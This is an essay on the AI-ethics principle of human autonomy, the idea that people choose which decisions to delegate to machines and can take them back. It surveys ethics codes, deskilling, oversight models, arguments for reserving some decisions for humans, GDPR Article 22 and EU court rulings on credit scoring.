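# Human autonomy as a principle for automated decisions: responsibility, skill and public trust

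## What the principle of human autonomy says

In the ethics of artificial intelligence, the principle of human autonomy holds that people should keep the power to choose which decisions they hand to machines, and to take any of them back. Research institutes, expert groups and UN agencies have included versions of it in their codes of AI ethics since 2017. The principle covers decisions ranging from choosing a driving route to granting a bank loan or parole.

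The idea comes from medical ethics. Patients have the right to decide which treatment they accept, so a surgeon who is sure an operation is right still needs the patient's consent. Bioethicists commonly group this respect for autonomy with three other principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm) and justice.

In *AI4People*, written for a European committee of twelve experts chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) applied all four bioethics principles to AI. They collected 47 principles from six existing codes and found that the four fitted them surprisingly well but left out explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

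They started from four opportunities, each with a matching risk. AI could free people for more interesting lives, as the washing machine freed them from housework, but it could also make old skills worthless faster than people can learn new ones. It could let people do more, but nobody may answer for the results because everyone treats the system as a black box. It could raise what a whole society can achieve, but people may give away decisions they ought to supervise. It could help many parties coordinate on problems such as climate change, but constant nudging may change people's habits to suit the machines.

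The committee did not oppose delegation. It considered too little use of AI a problem too, and it denied that agency is zero-sum, because a person may be able to do more after handing over some tasks. On this view, even nudging can be harmless if people choose it themselves, as they do when they set an alarm clock.

### The decide-to-delegate principle

Medicine offered a model of autonomy that only partly fits AI. Patients usually lose autonomy because illness or injury takes away their mental capacity to decide, whereas people who adopt AI, Floridi and colleagues argued, willingly cede some of their decision-making power. The problem then is how much to cede and on what terms.

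The committee's answer, which it called "meta-autonomy" or a "decide-to-delegate" model, has two parts. First, people "should always retain the power to decide which decisions to take", keeping a choice where necessary and giving it up where reasons such as efficacy outweigh the loss of control. Second, every delegation should stay "overridable in principle", so that people can resume making the decision themselves. The committee's example is a pilot who switches off the autopilot and flies the plane by hand.

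The principle allows an airline, a hospital or a tax office to automate a task from end to end, provided that people chose the arrangement and can undo it. It doesn't require a person to make each decision, or even to look at each one.

The meaning of "in principle" also matters a good deal. The pilot can take back control because the cockpit has a switch and the pilot still knows how to fly. A hospital that let its radiologists go five years ago could cancel its contract for scan-reading software tomorrow, but it would then have nobody to read the scans. It is unclear from the text whether that hospital satisfies the second clause.

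It is also unclear which decisions the principle covers. The 2018 paper attributes intrinsic value to human choice at least in "significant decisions", which it does not define, and recommends that the public help settle which tasks should never be given to AI. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) restates the principle without that qualification or the word "always". Both papers add the condition that the choice of who decides must rest on knowledge of how the AI would act in a person's place. Without that knowledge, a person who delegates to an AI is not making a real choice.

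### How four codes word it

The closest wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which are older than AI4People. The 23 principles came out of a conference of AI researchers and others, and the institute reports that at least 90% of participants supported each one. Under principle 16, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in pursuit of objectives that humans have chosen. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, explains the part about objectives with a self-driving car. Many people would gladly let the car pick the route, but they might not let it pick the destination. The Asilomar principle has no second clause, and it leaves open whether people can take back a delegated decision.

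The autonomy principle in Dilhac, Abrassart and colleagues' *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) concerns people's control over their own lives. It rules out systems that impose a lifestyle through surveillance or incentives, and systems that create dependency by capturing attention. A university team in Montréal, led by the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, had taken a draft to more than 500 citizens, experts and other stakeholders. The draft rested on seven values and the final text has ten, according to Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. This revision is probably why the final text lacks a sentence that AI4People quotes from the declaration, on promoting human autonomy and controlling the autonomy of computers.

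The Montréal text also addresses delegation under responsibility. Where a decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, a human being must take the final decision, "where time and circumstance permit". This is stricter than the decide-to-delegate principle because nobody may simply choose to automate such decisions. Narrower forms of this requirement also exist in law. But the exception for time and circumstance makes the requirement looser too, since a busy office could claim that it never has time.

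The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI addresses manipulation first in its principle of human autonomy. AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans", and should leave people a meaningful opportunity to choose, according to the wording reproduced in the online entry *Respect for human autonomy*. The group derived a requirement of human oversight from this principle, as PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* shows. The summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists three ways to meet this requirement: keeping people in the loop, on the loop or in command.

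The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its guidance on AI for health in 2021, and the International Telecommunication Union republished it as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). Autonomy is the first of the guidance's six principles. Under this principle, humans should "remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions", staff should have the information they need to use a system safely, and patients should understand its role in their care. WHO's summary treats a transfer of power to machines mainly as a danger to guard against, whereas AI4People treats it as something people may reasonably choose.

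These texts have hardly changed since. The Future of Life Institute still publishes the 2017 list, and the latest follow-up on the Commission's page is a self-assessment checklist from July 2020. WHO has been more active, adding guidance on large multi-modal models, which handle several kinds of data such as text and images. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* dates that guidance to 2025 and puts the protection of human autonomy first among the principles common to the series.

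So the codes all use the word "autonomy" but agree less on what it requires. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, makes the same criticism of AI policy generally and points to the practical problem. A ban on manipulating voters online does not give the passenger of a driverless car authority over the car, so a legislator who wants to "protect autonomy" has to know which of these protections to provide.

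### Competence and authenticity

Philosophers define personal autonomy more exactly, as the capacity to govern oneself. They commonly require competence, meaning that the person can reason, reflect, control impulses and get adequate information. They also require authenticity, meaning that the values behind the decision are the person's own.

Authenticity is harder to check, because outside influences shape everyone's values. Prunkl borrows a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. Watching what users do is therefore not enough. Suppose a video service shows someone a narrow range of films for a year, and that person comes to like only those. The viewing figures will look like evidence of satisfied preferences, but only the viewer, after thinking about how the taste arose,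 can show whether they stand by it.

Prunkl adds that autonomous people need meaningful options and the ability to act on them. The decide-to-delegate principle protects one such option, deciding for oneself. It does not guarantee competence or authenticity. A company could leave its customers free to choose whether to delegate and still manipulate them into delegating everything. By contrast, a person might hand all household budgeting to software after thinking it over and be no less self-governing than before.

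### Whose autonomy

Suppose a benefits office buys software that screens incoming claims and flags some for possible fraud. A caseworker reads each flagged claim and either stops the payment or overrides the flag and lets the payment go through.

The company that built the software is its developer, and the office that put it to use is its deployer. The caseworker is the decision-maker, the person who decides with the system's help. She is also the system's overseer, because her job includes checking its output. The claimant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

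The office's managers hold the power to delegate, since they bought the software and can switch it off. The caseworker can reverse a single output by overruling a flag, but she can't return the screening of claims to people. The claimant can do neither, and may not know that the software exists. AI4People's word "willingly" describes the managers well enough, but it is doubtful whether it describes the caseworker, and it doesn't describe the claimant.

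The analogy with medicine is weaker here. Patients decide whether to consent to treatment because it is their body, but in the benefits office the person with the most to lose has no say in what is delegated. Floridi and Cowls saw this difficulty and asked whether "we" are the patient receiving the treatment of AI or the doctor prescribing it. They replied that it depends on who "we" are, since a small fraction of humanity develops systems that change the lives of almost everyone else. They left this inequality to the principle of justice.

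WHO's guidance names more than one holder of autonomy. UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021) reports that machines could challenge the autonomy of "providers and patients". A doctor and a patient may want different things from the same system.

The public, which pays for the benefits office and lives under its rules, exercises its autonomy collectively. Through elections and legislation, it can permit, limit or forbid automated fraud screening, and taxpayers might well vote for a screening tool that claimants would refuse. The Montréal text gives citizens a part in debating the objectives and limits of public systems that affect their lives.

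More autonomy for one party can mean less for another. If the managers give caseworkers more freedom to override the software, a claimant gains some protection from it but depends more on the caseworker's mood. *Design for Human Autonomy* (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what a person needs in order to have autonomy in each setting, and what that autonomy allows them to do. A driver, for example, has to pass a test to get a licence and may then drive anywhere. In the benefits office, caseworkers get authority over flags through training and a job contract, but claimants have no way to earn comparable power.

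### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the debate uses terms that describe where a person stands in relation to an automated process. A person in the loop approves each decision, as in the benefits office described earlier, where a caseworker rules on every flagged claim. In a military example from *Principles into Practice*, a pilot in the loop uses AI to identify a target and then explicitly authorises each stage of the attack. A person on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself and steps in when needed. In the benefits office, the software would stop payments automatically, and the caseworker would watch a screen and reverse the stops that looked wrong.

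Sources use these terms differently. For example, datacraft's *Human oversight*, which draws on EU definitions, counts intervention during a system's design as being on the loop. The expert group's third option, human in command, roughly means that people keep control over whether and when to use the system, so it is the closest to the decide-to-delegate principle. AI4People also describes a "post loop" stage, when people repair harm after it has happened, and warns that people who delegate carelessly may lose the ability to do even that.

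Some lawyers would drop the metaphor. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that it helped with simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems have grown more complex.

The benefits office also has an older problem. A caseworker who agrees with every flag is in the loop, but the outcome is the same as it would be without her. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Writers who want more than a person's presence call for "meaningful human control", which means that the system must respond to human reasons and that it must be possible to trace its acts to a person who understands them.

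### Responsibility, skill and trust

People may value the choice to delegate for its own sake, but supporters of the principle also expect it to support accountability, preserve human skill and build public trust. AI4People discusses all three concerns but does not rest them on the autonomy principle alone. It places accountability under explicability and the loss of skill under the risks to self-realisation, and it ties public trust to openness, public engagement and ways to get redress. It is therefore an open question how far the power to delegate decisions and take them back can achieve these aims by itself.

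The first promise is that responsibility stays with those who hold power over automated decisions. Responsibility here includes moral responsibility, which means someone can fairly be blamed; accountability, which means having to explain and answer for a decision; and liability, which means being legally bound to pay for or repair the harm. These can fall on different people. Suppose the software wrongly flags a claim, the caseworker approves stopping the payments without reading the file, and the claimant loses her flat. The caseworker may deserve blame, the head of the office may have to explain the decision to auditors, and the compensation may come out of the office's budget.

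Supporters reason that if people keep the choice to delegate, there will always be somebody who made the choice and can answer for it. WHO's guidance offers a procedure for this called "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate a system while it is being built and used, with set points of human supervision. The Montréal text is more equivocal. It allows only human beings to be held responsible for decisions that stem from an AI's recommendations, but describes blaming those who developed or used a system as unreasonable if the system was proven reliable and worked as intended. If such a system seriously harms someone and it still seems that somebody should be to blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

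The second promise is that people who may have to take back a decision will still have the skill to make it. They can lose that skill through lack of practice after a task is delegated (deskilling), or never acquire it because machines did the work that would have taught it (never-skilling). Floridi and colleagues worried about medical diagnosis and aviation, where a malfunction or an attack could leave people facing a task they can no longer do. WHO likewise warned that AI could degrade health workers' skills. The right to take over a decision doesn't by itself give people practice in making it. Caseworkers who for years have read only the claims that the software flagged may have lost the ability to spot a suspicious one unaided, and a new recruit may never have had it.

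The third promise is that the public will have reason to trust the systems in use. AI4People claims that people will accept AI only if they see real benefits, and risks that someone can prevent, reduce, insure against or put right. Whether people have reason to trust an organisation depends on whether it deserves their trust, but they can trust one that doesn't. For example, the benefits office could print "a caseworker reviews every flagged claim" at the top of its letters. This might well reassure claimants whether the caseworker spends an hour on each file or ten seconds.

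## The case for keeping the choice to delegate in human hands

The strongest argument for the decide-to-delegate principle starts from the value of choosing and ends with a duty to preserve skill. It has four steps:

1. For significant decisions, human choice has value in itself, apart from how well the choice turns out.
2. Delegating such a decision respects that value only if people know what they are agreeing to and can take the decision back.
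3. People can take a decision back only if they know how the system is acting and are able to do the task.
4. So anyone who accepts the principle has already accepted a duty to explain systems and to preserve skill.

Most of this argument comes from Floridi and colleagues, but they list deskilling as a separate danger, whereas the third step makes it part of the principle and ties it to responsibility. Suppose the claimant who lost her flat asks why the head of the benefits office should answer for it. One reason is that the head chose the software. Another is that the head could have switched it off, but that is true only if someone in the office can still assess a claim without it. If nobody can, the head must still answer for letting the skill disappear, though a caseworker who never had a chance to learn it has a good excuse.

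In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose that a person who takes over from an AI becomes fully responsible for what follows only if they have regained the capacity to decide. Until then, they share responsibility with the developers, the deployers and whoever authorised the system. Without this condition, an organisation could wear down its staff's abilities and then blame them for failing to step in. The rule seems fair, but the paper is theoretical, and Margondai and colleagues admit that they can't yet measure the capacity it depends on.

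### Why choosing matters

The philosopher Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, began by observing that whether an outcome came from someone's choice can matter a great deal to moral judgement. It is less obvious why people should want the choice, a question Walker (2020) considers for patients in *Value of choice*. Patients may want to choose because they expect a better result, but then they should defer to a doctor who judges better and has their interests at heart. They may want to shape their own lives, but picking between two very similar antibiotics hardly does that. Even so, they may value having the choice without ever using it. Scanlon calls this value symbolic, since refusing people a choice can mark them as unfit to make it.

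The hope of a better result does not support step 1, because that reason for choosing disappears once a machine chooses better. The other two reasons, shaping one's own life and having the standing to choose, don't depend on accuracy in that way. They also fit the principle well, since a patient can keep the standing to choose while leaving nearly everything to the doctor.

But these reasons apply to people making choices about their own lives. A caseworker who stops other people's benefits is hardly shaping her own life. In the benefits office, step 1 mainly protects claimants and the voting public, and it protects the managers' choice only because they act for others. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on substantive responsibility*, discusses the related judgement that preventing harms people cannot avoid by choosing well should come before preventing harms they can. By this measure, a claimant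 whose payments stop without warning has a stronger complaint than someone who signed up for a bad budgeting app.

### Which decisions are significant

In *Human Control Principle*, Conn (2017) discusses a car that picks its passenger's destination, then a harder example, weapons that choose whom to kill. The car's decision matters because where to eat is the passenger's own business, even if the wrong restaurant does almost no harm, while a wrong killing is a catastrophe whoever decides.

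Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would give to an AI that could do all of it. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, which ranged from booking travel to support in emotional distress. They would hand over more in communication and travel than in health, mental health and work. People who feared that life would become less fulfilling wanted less automation, while privacy worries had no independent effect on how much automation people wanted.

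The researchers conclude from the written answers that people want "bounded autonomy", with the AI doing much of the work and a person keeping some involvement or the final say. Their counts only weakly support the claim about the final say. Answers could fall into more than one category, and about 66% asked for help alongside the person, 48% asked the AI to do the task itself, and under 9% explicitly kept a right to review, choose or override. People who wanted no AI at all did not get the question, so the last figure may understate the demand for control. The survey also covered only people's own affairs, so it is weak evidence of what they would accept from a benefits office.

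Experts and the public may disagree about which decisions to delegate. Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit of 844 work tasks by Shao and colleagues. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human agency than experts thought technically necessary. Floridi and colleagues want the public to help decide what to delegate, but they don't say whose view should prevail if the disagreement persists.

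The deployer should not set the threshold alone, because an office could exempt itself from the principle by classing a stopped payment as a minor administrative step. A sum that is trivial in the office's budget may be a week's food for the claimant. It seems fairest to measure significance by what the decision subject stands to lose, and to let a body that answers to decision subjects set the threshold, which for public benefits means the legislature.

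### Consent that people can withdraw

Step 2 requires informed consent, and a click is poor evidence of it. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* describes someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on the terms of a software update without reading them. That person made a choice, but it would be odd to say they had weighed the terms.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, can make it hard to find any point at which the user chose to delegate. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that agents often decide for themselves when and how to act. It cites research by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people feel more in control when they start the delegation themselves than when the system does.

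The demand that people be able to take a decision back is more plausible for a standing authority to make decisions than for every single act, where it looks too strong. People sell houses and consent to amputations, and these decisions are still their own even though they are final. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, compares AI agents with delegation inside organisations, where people who delegate do not permanently lose their authority. Users should likewise be able to suspend, change or end what they have delegated as circumstances change. Mateescu lists preserving practical human capacities as a further condition of legitimate delegation. If step 3 holds, a usable right to withdraw already includes this condition.

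### Whether autonomous machines make people less autonomous

Floridi and Cowls warned that the growth of artificial autonomy may undermine human autonomy. Prunkl replies in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI* that "autonomy" means only working without a human operator when applied to a system, but governing oneself when applied to a person. A machine can therefore become more independent without reducing anyone's autonomy.

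In Prunkl's example, Sarah is busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. Nobody forced her to ask him, or to eat what he buys, so she has not given up her autonomy. Prunkl thinks the same reasoning applies to software, provided the delegation is voluntary and informed.

The case is harder if Sarah has no time to shop and has to ask John. Prunkl replies that dependence alone can't be the problem, because everyone depends on other people and on things like electricity. What matters is whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. An automated loan decision may close off an applicant's plans, and a recommendation algorithm may keep people on a platform longer than they would approve of on reflection. But Prunkl traces these harms mainly to how people use the systems and in what setting. The applicant would be no better off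 if a bank clerk applied the same lending rule by hand.

Prunkl's claim seems right but modest, since it denies only an inherent trade-off and allows that some risks may grow as AI spreads. Michael Schrage of MIT goes further, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, and holds that every delegated decision transfers a little human agency to a machine. That is hard to believe of one grocery order, but more believable of a thousand delegated decisions, after which a person may be out of practice. Refusing all help has drawbacks too. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma in which people are either overwhelmed by complex decisions or steered by whoever designs the options.

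Sarah's case is also easy because she eats what John buys, whereas the managers of the benefits office do not go without the payments their software stops.

### A switch and the power to use it

In AI4People's example, the pilot has a switch to turn off the autopilot and permission to use it, and so has the formal power to take back control. The pilot can use that power only if they notice that something is wrong, have time to act and know how to fly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists similar conditions for any safety measure that relies on people stepping in: enough information, enough time and a workable means of stopping the system.

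Each condition can fail while the person keeps the formal power to decide. According to *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), the pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX incidents did not know what was failing or how to correct it. The paper also describes NarxCare, software that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. Doctors may prescribe more than it advises, but few would call that choice free, because those who do are labelled overprescribers and could lose their licence or face prosecution. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the point that people who keep the final choice over whether to use something an AI has produced can approve it without controlling it. For example, someone who approves a program they cannot read has little control over what it does.

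The hospital that let its radiologists go can formally revoke the delegation but can't use that power in practice. If "overridable in principle" required only the formal power, any software contract with a cancellation clause would meet the requirement, and the principle would protect almost nothing.

Step 3 still needs correcting, because the person who revokes a delegation need not have the skill to do the task. The skill does have to exist somewhere within reach, perhaps in a colleague or a reserve team. A patient can dismiss a surgeon without knowing how to operate because there are other surgeons. Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* explains why delegating to a machine may differ. When one person takes over a job from another, a human being still knows how to do it and can explain it.

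Some systems do work too large for any human, such as processing enormous amounts of data. Revoking the delegation then means going without that work or using a cruder method. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut such a system down and still have no acceptable way to continue an essential service afterwards. For these systems, the duty to preserve skill becomes a duty to maintain a working fallback.

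Margondai and colleagues accept that people can relearn forgotten skills faster than they first learned them, but argue that a pilot or a doctor needs the skill at the moment of taking over, when an emergency doesn't allow time to relearn it.

### What decision support does to the person who decides

Buijsman and colleagues study the "domain-specific autonomy" of people who use AI advice in their work, such as doctors and judges. This is self-government within one area of skill, so a doctor could lose it in diagnosis and keep it everywhere else.

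Buijsman and colleagues' first concern is that AI systems seldom show when they are failing. Someone who picks up a broken shovel can see and feel the damage, and a radiologist running an MRI scan notices when the patient stops holding their breath, and pauses the scan. But an image classifier that relies too much on colour may mistake another yellow object for a banana, and minimal changes to an input can produce a wildly wrong answer with high confidence. The user knows roughly how often the system is right, but not whether to doubt it in a particular case. Buijsman and colleagues describe this as damage to metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking, which leaves people equally sure of themselves whether they are following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

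Explaining the outputs, the obvious remedy, has disappointed so far. In the studies reviewed, popular kinds of explanation did not help users reject more wrong outputs or predict what the system would do with new inputs. The call for explanation in step 4 is therefore premature. To revoke the delegation in time, people need a sign that a particular output may be wrong, and an explanation helps only if it provides one.

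Competence can also decay over the years. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies of doctors, auditors and financial professionals, and distinguish losing knowledge from losing confidence in one's unaided judgement. Losing confidence is enough to keep people from taking back decisions they have delegated. A caseworker who still assesses claims well but no longer believes she does will let the system's flags stand.

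The other half of autonomy, authenticity, is at risk when a person's values shift without their noticing. On this view, people must at least be able to notice the shift, because otherwise they can't ask whether it fits who they are. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with a biased writing assistant. They were more likely than a control group to repeat its bias when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it went against it. In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI went on making more errors after they stopped using it.

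These experiments show that a tool can still influence people after they stop using it, but not that the influence lasts for years. The image study tested people on a single unaided task, and making a mistake about an image is quite different from changing one's values. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the build-up of influence over time as a hypothesis.

Unnoticed shifts in what people want may be a worse problem for the principle of human autonomy than lost skill. A person could be warned about the system, able to turn it off and still capable of doing the task, yet leave it on because years of using it have shaped what they want. Margondai and colleagues predict an extreme version, "preference inversion", in which people prefer to keep delegating, can no longer do the task, and deny or discount the loss. Their definition excludes people who delegate because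 the machine has an advantage and who know what they have given up.

### Design remedies

Most of the remedies in *Autonomy by Design* change the work around the software. One is to warn users when a case looks unlike the system's training data. Another is to bring in facts that the system leaves out. For example, NarxCare counts painkillers that a patient bought for a pet, so a second tool could point out prescriptions from a vet.

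The best evidence cited is for giving people and machines separate tasks. In one study, consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of a report than when they wrote it themselves. In a breast-screening study, by contrast, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and patients had further tests if either suspected cancer. Screening became more sensitive and took much less effort. The radiologists presumably kept their skills, since they did the whole task unaided, but the reported gains are in detection and efficiency.

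When people and machines must share a task, as in programming, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the AI, modelled on pilots' training. To protect values, they suggest adding small obstacles that make users stop and reflect, and adapting systems to different users' values. They acknowledge that the warnings and obstacles still need testing, and they know of no results on whether training can make up for missing failure signals.

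The benefits office could try some of this cheaply by having every caseworker assess a random batch of claims each month before seeing any flags. Margondai and colleagues propose something similar for clinicians, who would commit to a preliminary diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. Either practice would give the organisation a record of how well its staff judge without the system's help. The record would also help to show whether a caseworker who let a bad flag through could have known better.

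### Systems too fast to stop

Some systems leave even a skilled and well-informed person no time to act. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. He concluded that people "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really want (passage reproduced in *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*).

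An automatic emergency brake is a difficult case for the principle that people should be able to revoke their delegation of a decision to a machine. No driver can review the brake's decision in the fraction of a second before a crash. Requiring that drivers be able to revoke the delegation at that moment would rule out a device that saves lives, but without that requirement the right to revoke seems to mean very little.

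Defenders can reply that people exercise control before the system acts. The driver chooses a car with the brake, and engineers decide in advance when the brake may act. Mateescu's framework allows for this by limiting what a system may do alone, for example with a spending cap or a class of decisions that needs new authorisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also argues that people can have effective control without approving each action. Restricted permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide much of that control, as long as people can still restrain the system when conditions change.

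The reply works best where a limit makes mistakes repairable. Software at the benefits office could stop ten thousand payments overnight. If the rules let it only postpone payments, for no more than three days, a caseworker can undo a mistake before the rent is due. No such rule is possible for the brake. When an action is both fast and irreversible, people can revoke permission only for the next use, so for the current one they depend entirely on having met Wiener's condition of choosing the right purpose in the first place.

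Setting limits beforehand also shifts much of the control from caseworkers to the developers who build the limits in and the managers who approve them. Choosing a sensible limit takes skill too, because it requires understanding both how claims go wrong and how the software fails. People who have not handled a claim in years are badly placed to judge.

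## The case that some decisions must be made by a person

The decide-to-delegate principle would let a court choose to hand sentencing over to software. On a stronger view, there are some decisions a court has no right to hand over, even if it chooses to freely and no matter how well the software performs.

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a human must make high-stakes decisions when the decision-maker already has duties to the person concerned. Her examples are judges, doctors and citizens. She sets aside weapons and driverless cars, where events often move too fast for anyone to retake control. A judge can usually take time over a sentence, so the need for speed is a weak reason to give that decision to a machine.

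### Bearing the moral weight

The argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which everyone can claim simply for being a moral agent. Susienka thinks that in a high-stakes decision this respect requires a person to grasp what the outcome means for the life of whoever it affects, endorse it as their own judgement and take responsibility for it. She calls this "bearing the moral weight". A judge who reads out a sentence calculated by a program, without making up their own mind, is only reporting the program's output.

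Susienka argues that AI cannot take on this responsibility because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability. Even if a future system overcame those limits, she would still question whether people should give it the responsibility, since it would lack the relationship a doctor has with a patient.

On Susienka's view, a defendant loses something when a program decides the sentence, even if a judge would give the same sentence in every case. Because this complaint applies to correct decisions too, neither better accuracy nor a clear rule about whom to blame for mistakes can answer it.

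Susienka argues that a court using the same program for everyone would treat defendants identically but would not recognize them as equals, because no judge would have seen them as human beings of equal worth in a vulnerable position.

She also objects that a machine would judge her by her postcode, her parents' actions and statistics about similar people. Her claim that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability goes too far. A doctor who prescribes a drug because it helped most patients with the same condition is not ignoring the individual patient, and a judge who asks whether a defendant is likely to reoffend is also generalising from other people. The more plausible complaint is that somebody should check whether the generalisation fits the individual case.

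A harder problem is that human decision-makers often don't bear the weight of the decision either. A magistrate with forty cases to clear before lunch may barely look up at the defendant. Susienka would say that the magistrate should do better, and that turning to machines means giving up on improvement. This may be true, but a right to a human decision would not give this defendant the recognition that was the reason for wanting a human to decide.

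### What delegation does to the person who delegates

The second half of Susienka's argument concerns the dignity of people who hand decisions over. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracies start to break down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. If software worked out citizens' preferences from their data and acted on them, citizens might stop seeing their government's actions as their own. They would also get less practice deliberating with people who disagree with them.

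Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on someone in person may come to think the law is wrong. A program could apply the same law correctly in thousands of cases without anyone having to consider whether it should be followed.

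This is largely a prediction, and Susienka supports it more with analogies than with evidence. It is also more plausible for sentencing and lawmaking than for parking fines.

The two halves of Susienka's argument conflict over consent. She would not prevent people from having AI judges if they want them, and she accepts that someone from a country with a history of biased courts might prefer one. This makes sense if the human decision is the defendant's right, which only the defendant can waive. But the waiver does not protect the judge's dignity or the public's sense of responsibility. If those matter as much as she claims, the defendant's consent should not settle the question.

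She also allows that delegation may sometimes be the best option overall, for example when the alternative is a long delay. She wants public debate to settle which decisions to reserve for people, and expects these to be mostly about liberty, health and relationships. In those areas, a court or hospital's free choice to automate would not be enough to justify doing so. The benefits office managers' choice to buy fraud-screening software would also be insufficient if stopping someone's income counts as high-stakes.

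### Government that citizens cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) raises a related worry about government as a whole. "Algocracy" is his term for a system in which algorithms structure public decisions. He argues that a legitimate procedure should tend to produce good outcomes, and that the people living under it should be able to understand it and take part in it. Algorithms may improve the outcomes but make the procedure too opaque for people to participate meaningfully.

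Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, which holds that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the authority to rule them. He considers two responses. Governments could resist opaque algorithms by keeping them out of public decisions, but would lose real benefits. Or they could accommodate the algorithms, for example by helping people understand and monitor them. Danaher doubts that either response would work without the loss of other things people value in public decision-making.

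The argument is strong against opaque systems, but it doesn't show that a person must make each decision. Citizens may find a published points table applied by software easier to understand and dispute than an official's discretion. A caseworker who follows a score she can't explain doesn't make the procedure any clearer.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law partly adopts this view. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. A series of tests determines whether a decision is lawful.

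First, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. The article still applies if an employee merely passes on the result. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

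Second, the decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. A film recommendation would normally fall outside the article.

A decision that meets both tests is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies:

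- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face further restrictions.

An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception in Article 22 must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticises the law for giving no guidance on how to judge the quality of that human review. Where a law authorises the automation, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, so a claimant's access to a person at the benefits office could depend on what the legislature wrote.

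Article 22's exceptions make it weaker than the view that certain decisions must never be delegated to machines. People can consent to an automated decision, and legislatures can authorise one. In many cases, the article guarantees human intervention only after the automated decision.

### Two rulings on credit scores

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied unfavourable information. SCHUFA explained its scoring only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and maintained that its customers made the decisions.

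The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. A narrower reading would have left a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA and the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

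By the same reasoning, a flag that caseworkers nearly always follow might count as the decision, even though a caseworker formally rules on every claim. But the Court was considering a score that one organisation passed to another, so it is unclear how far the ruling applies within a single office.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of one. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority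 or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

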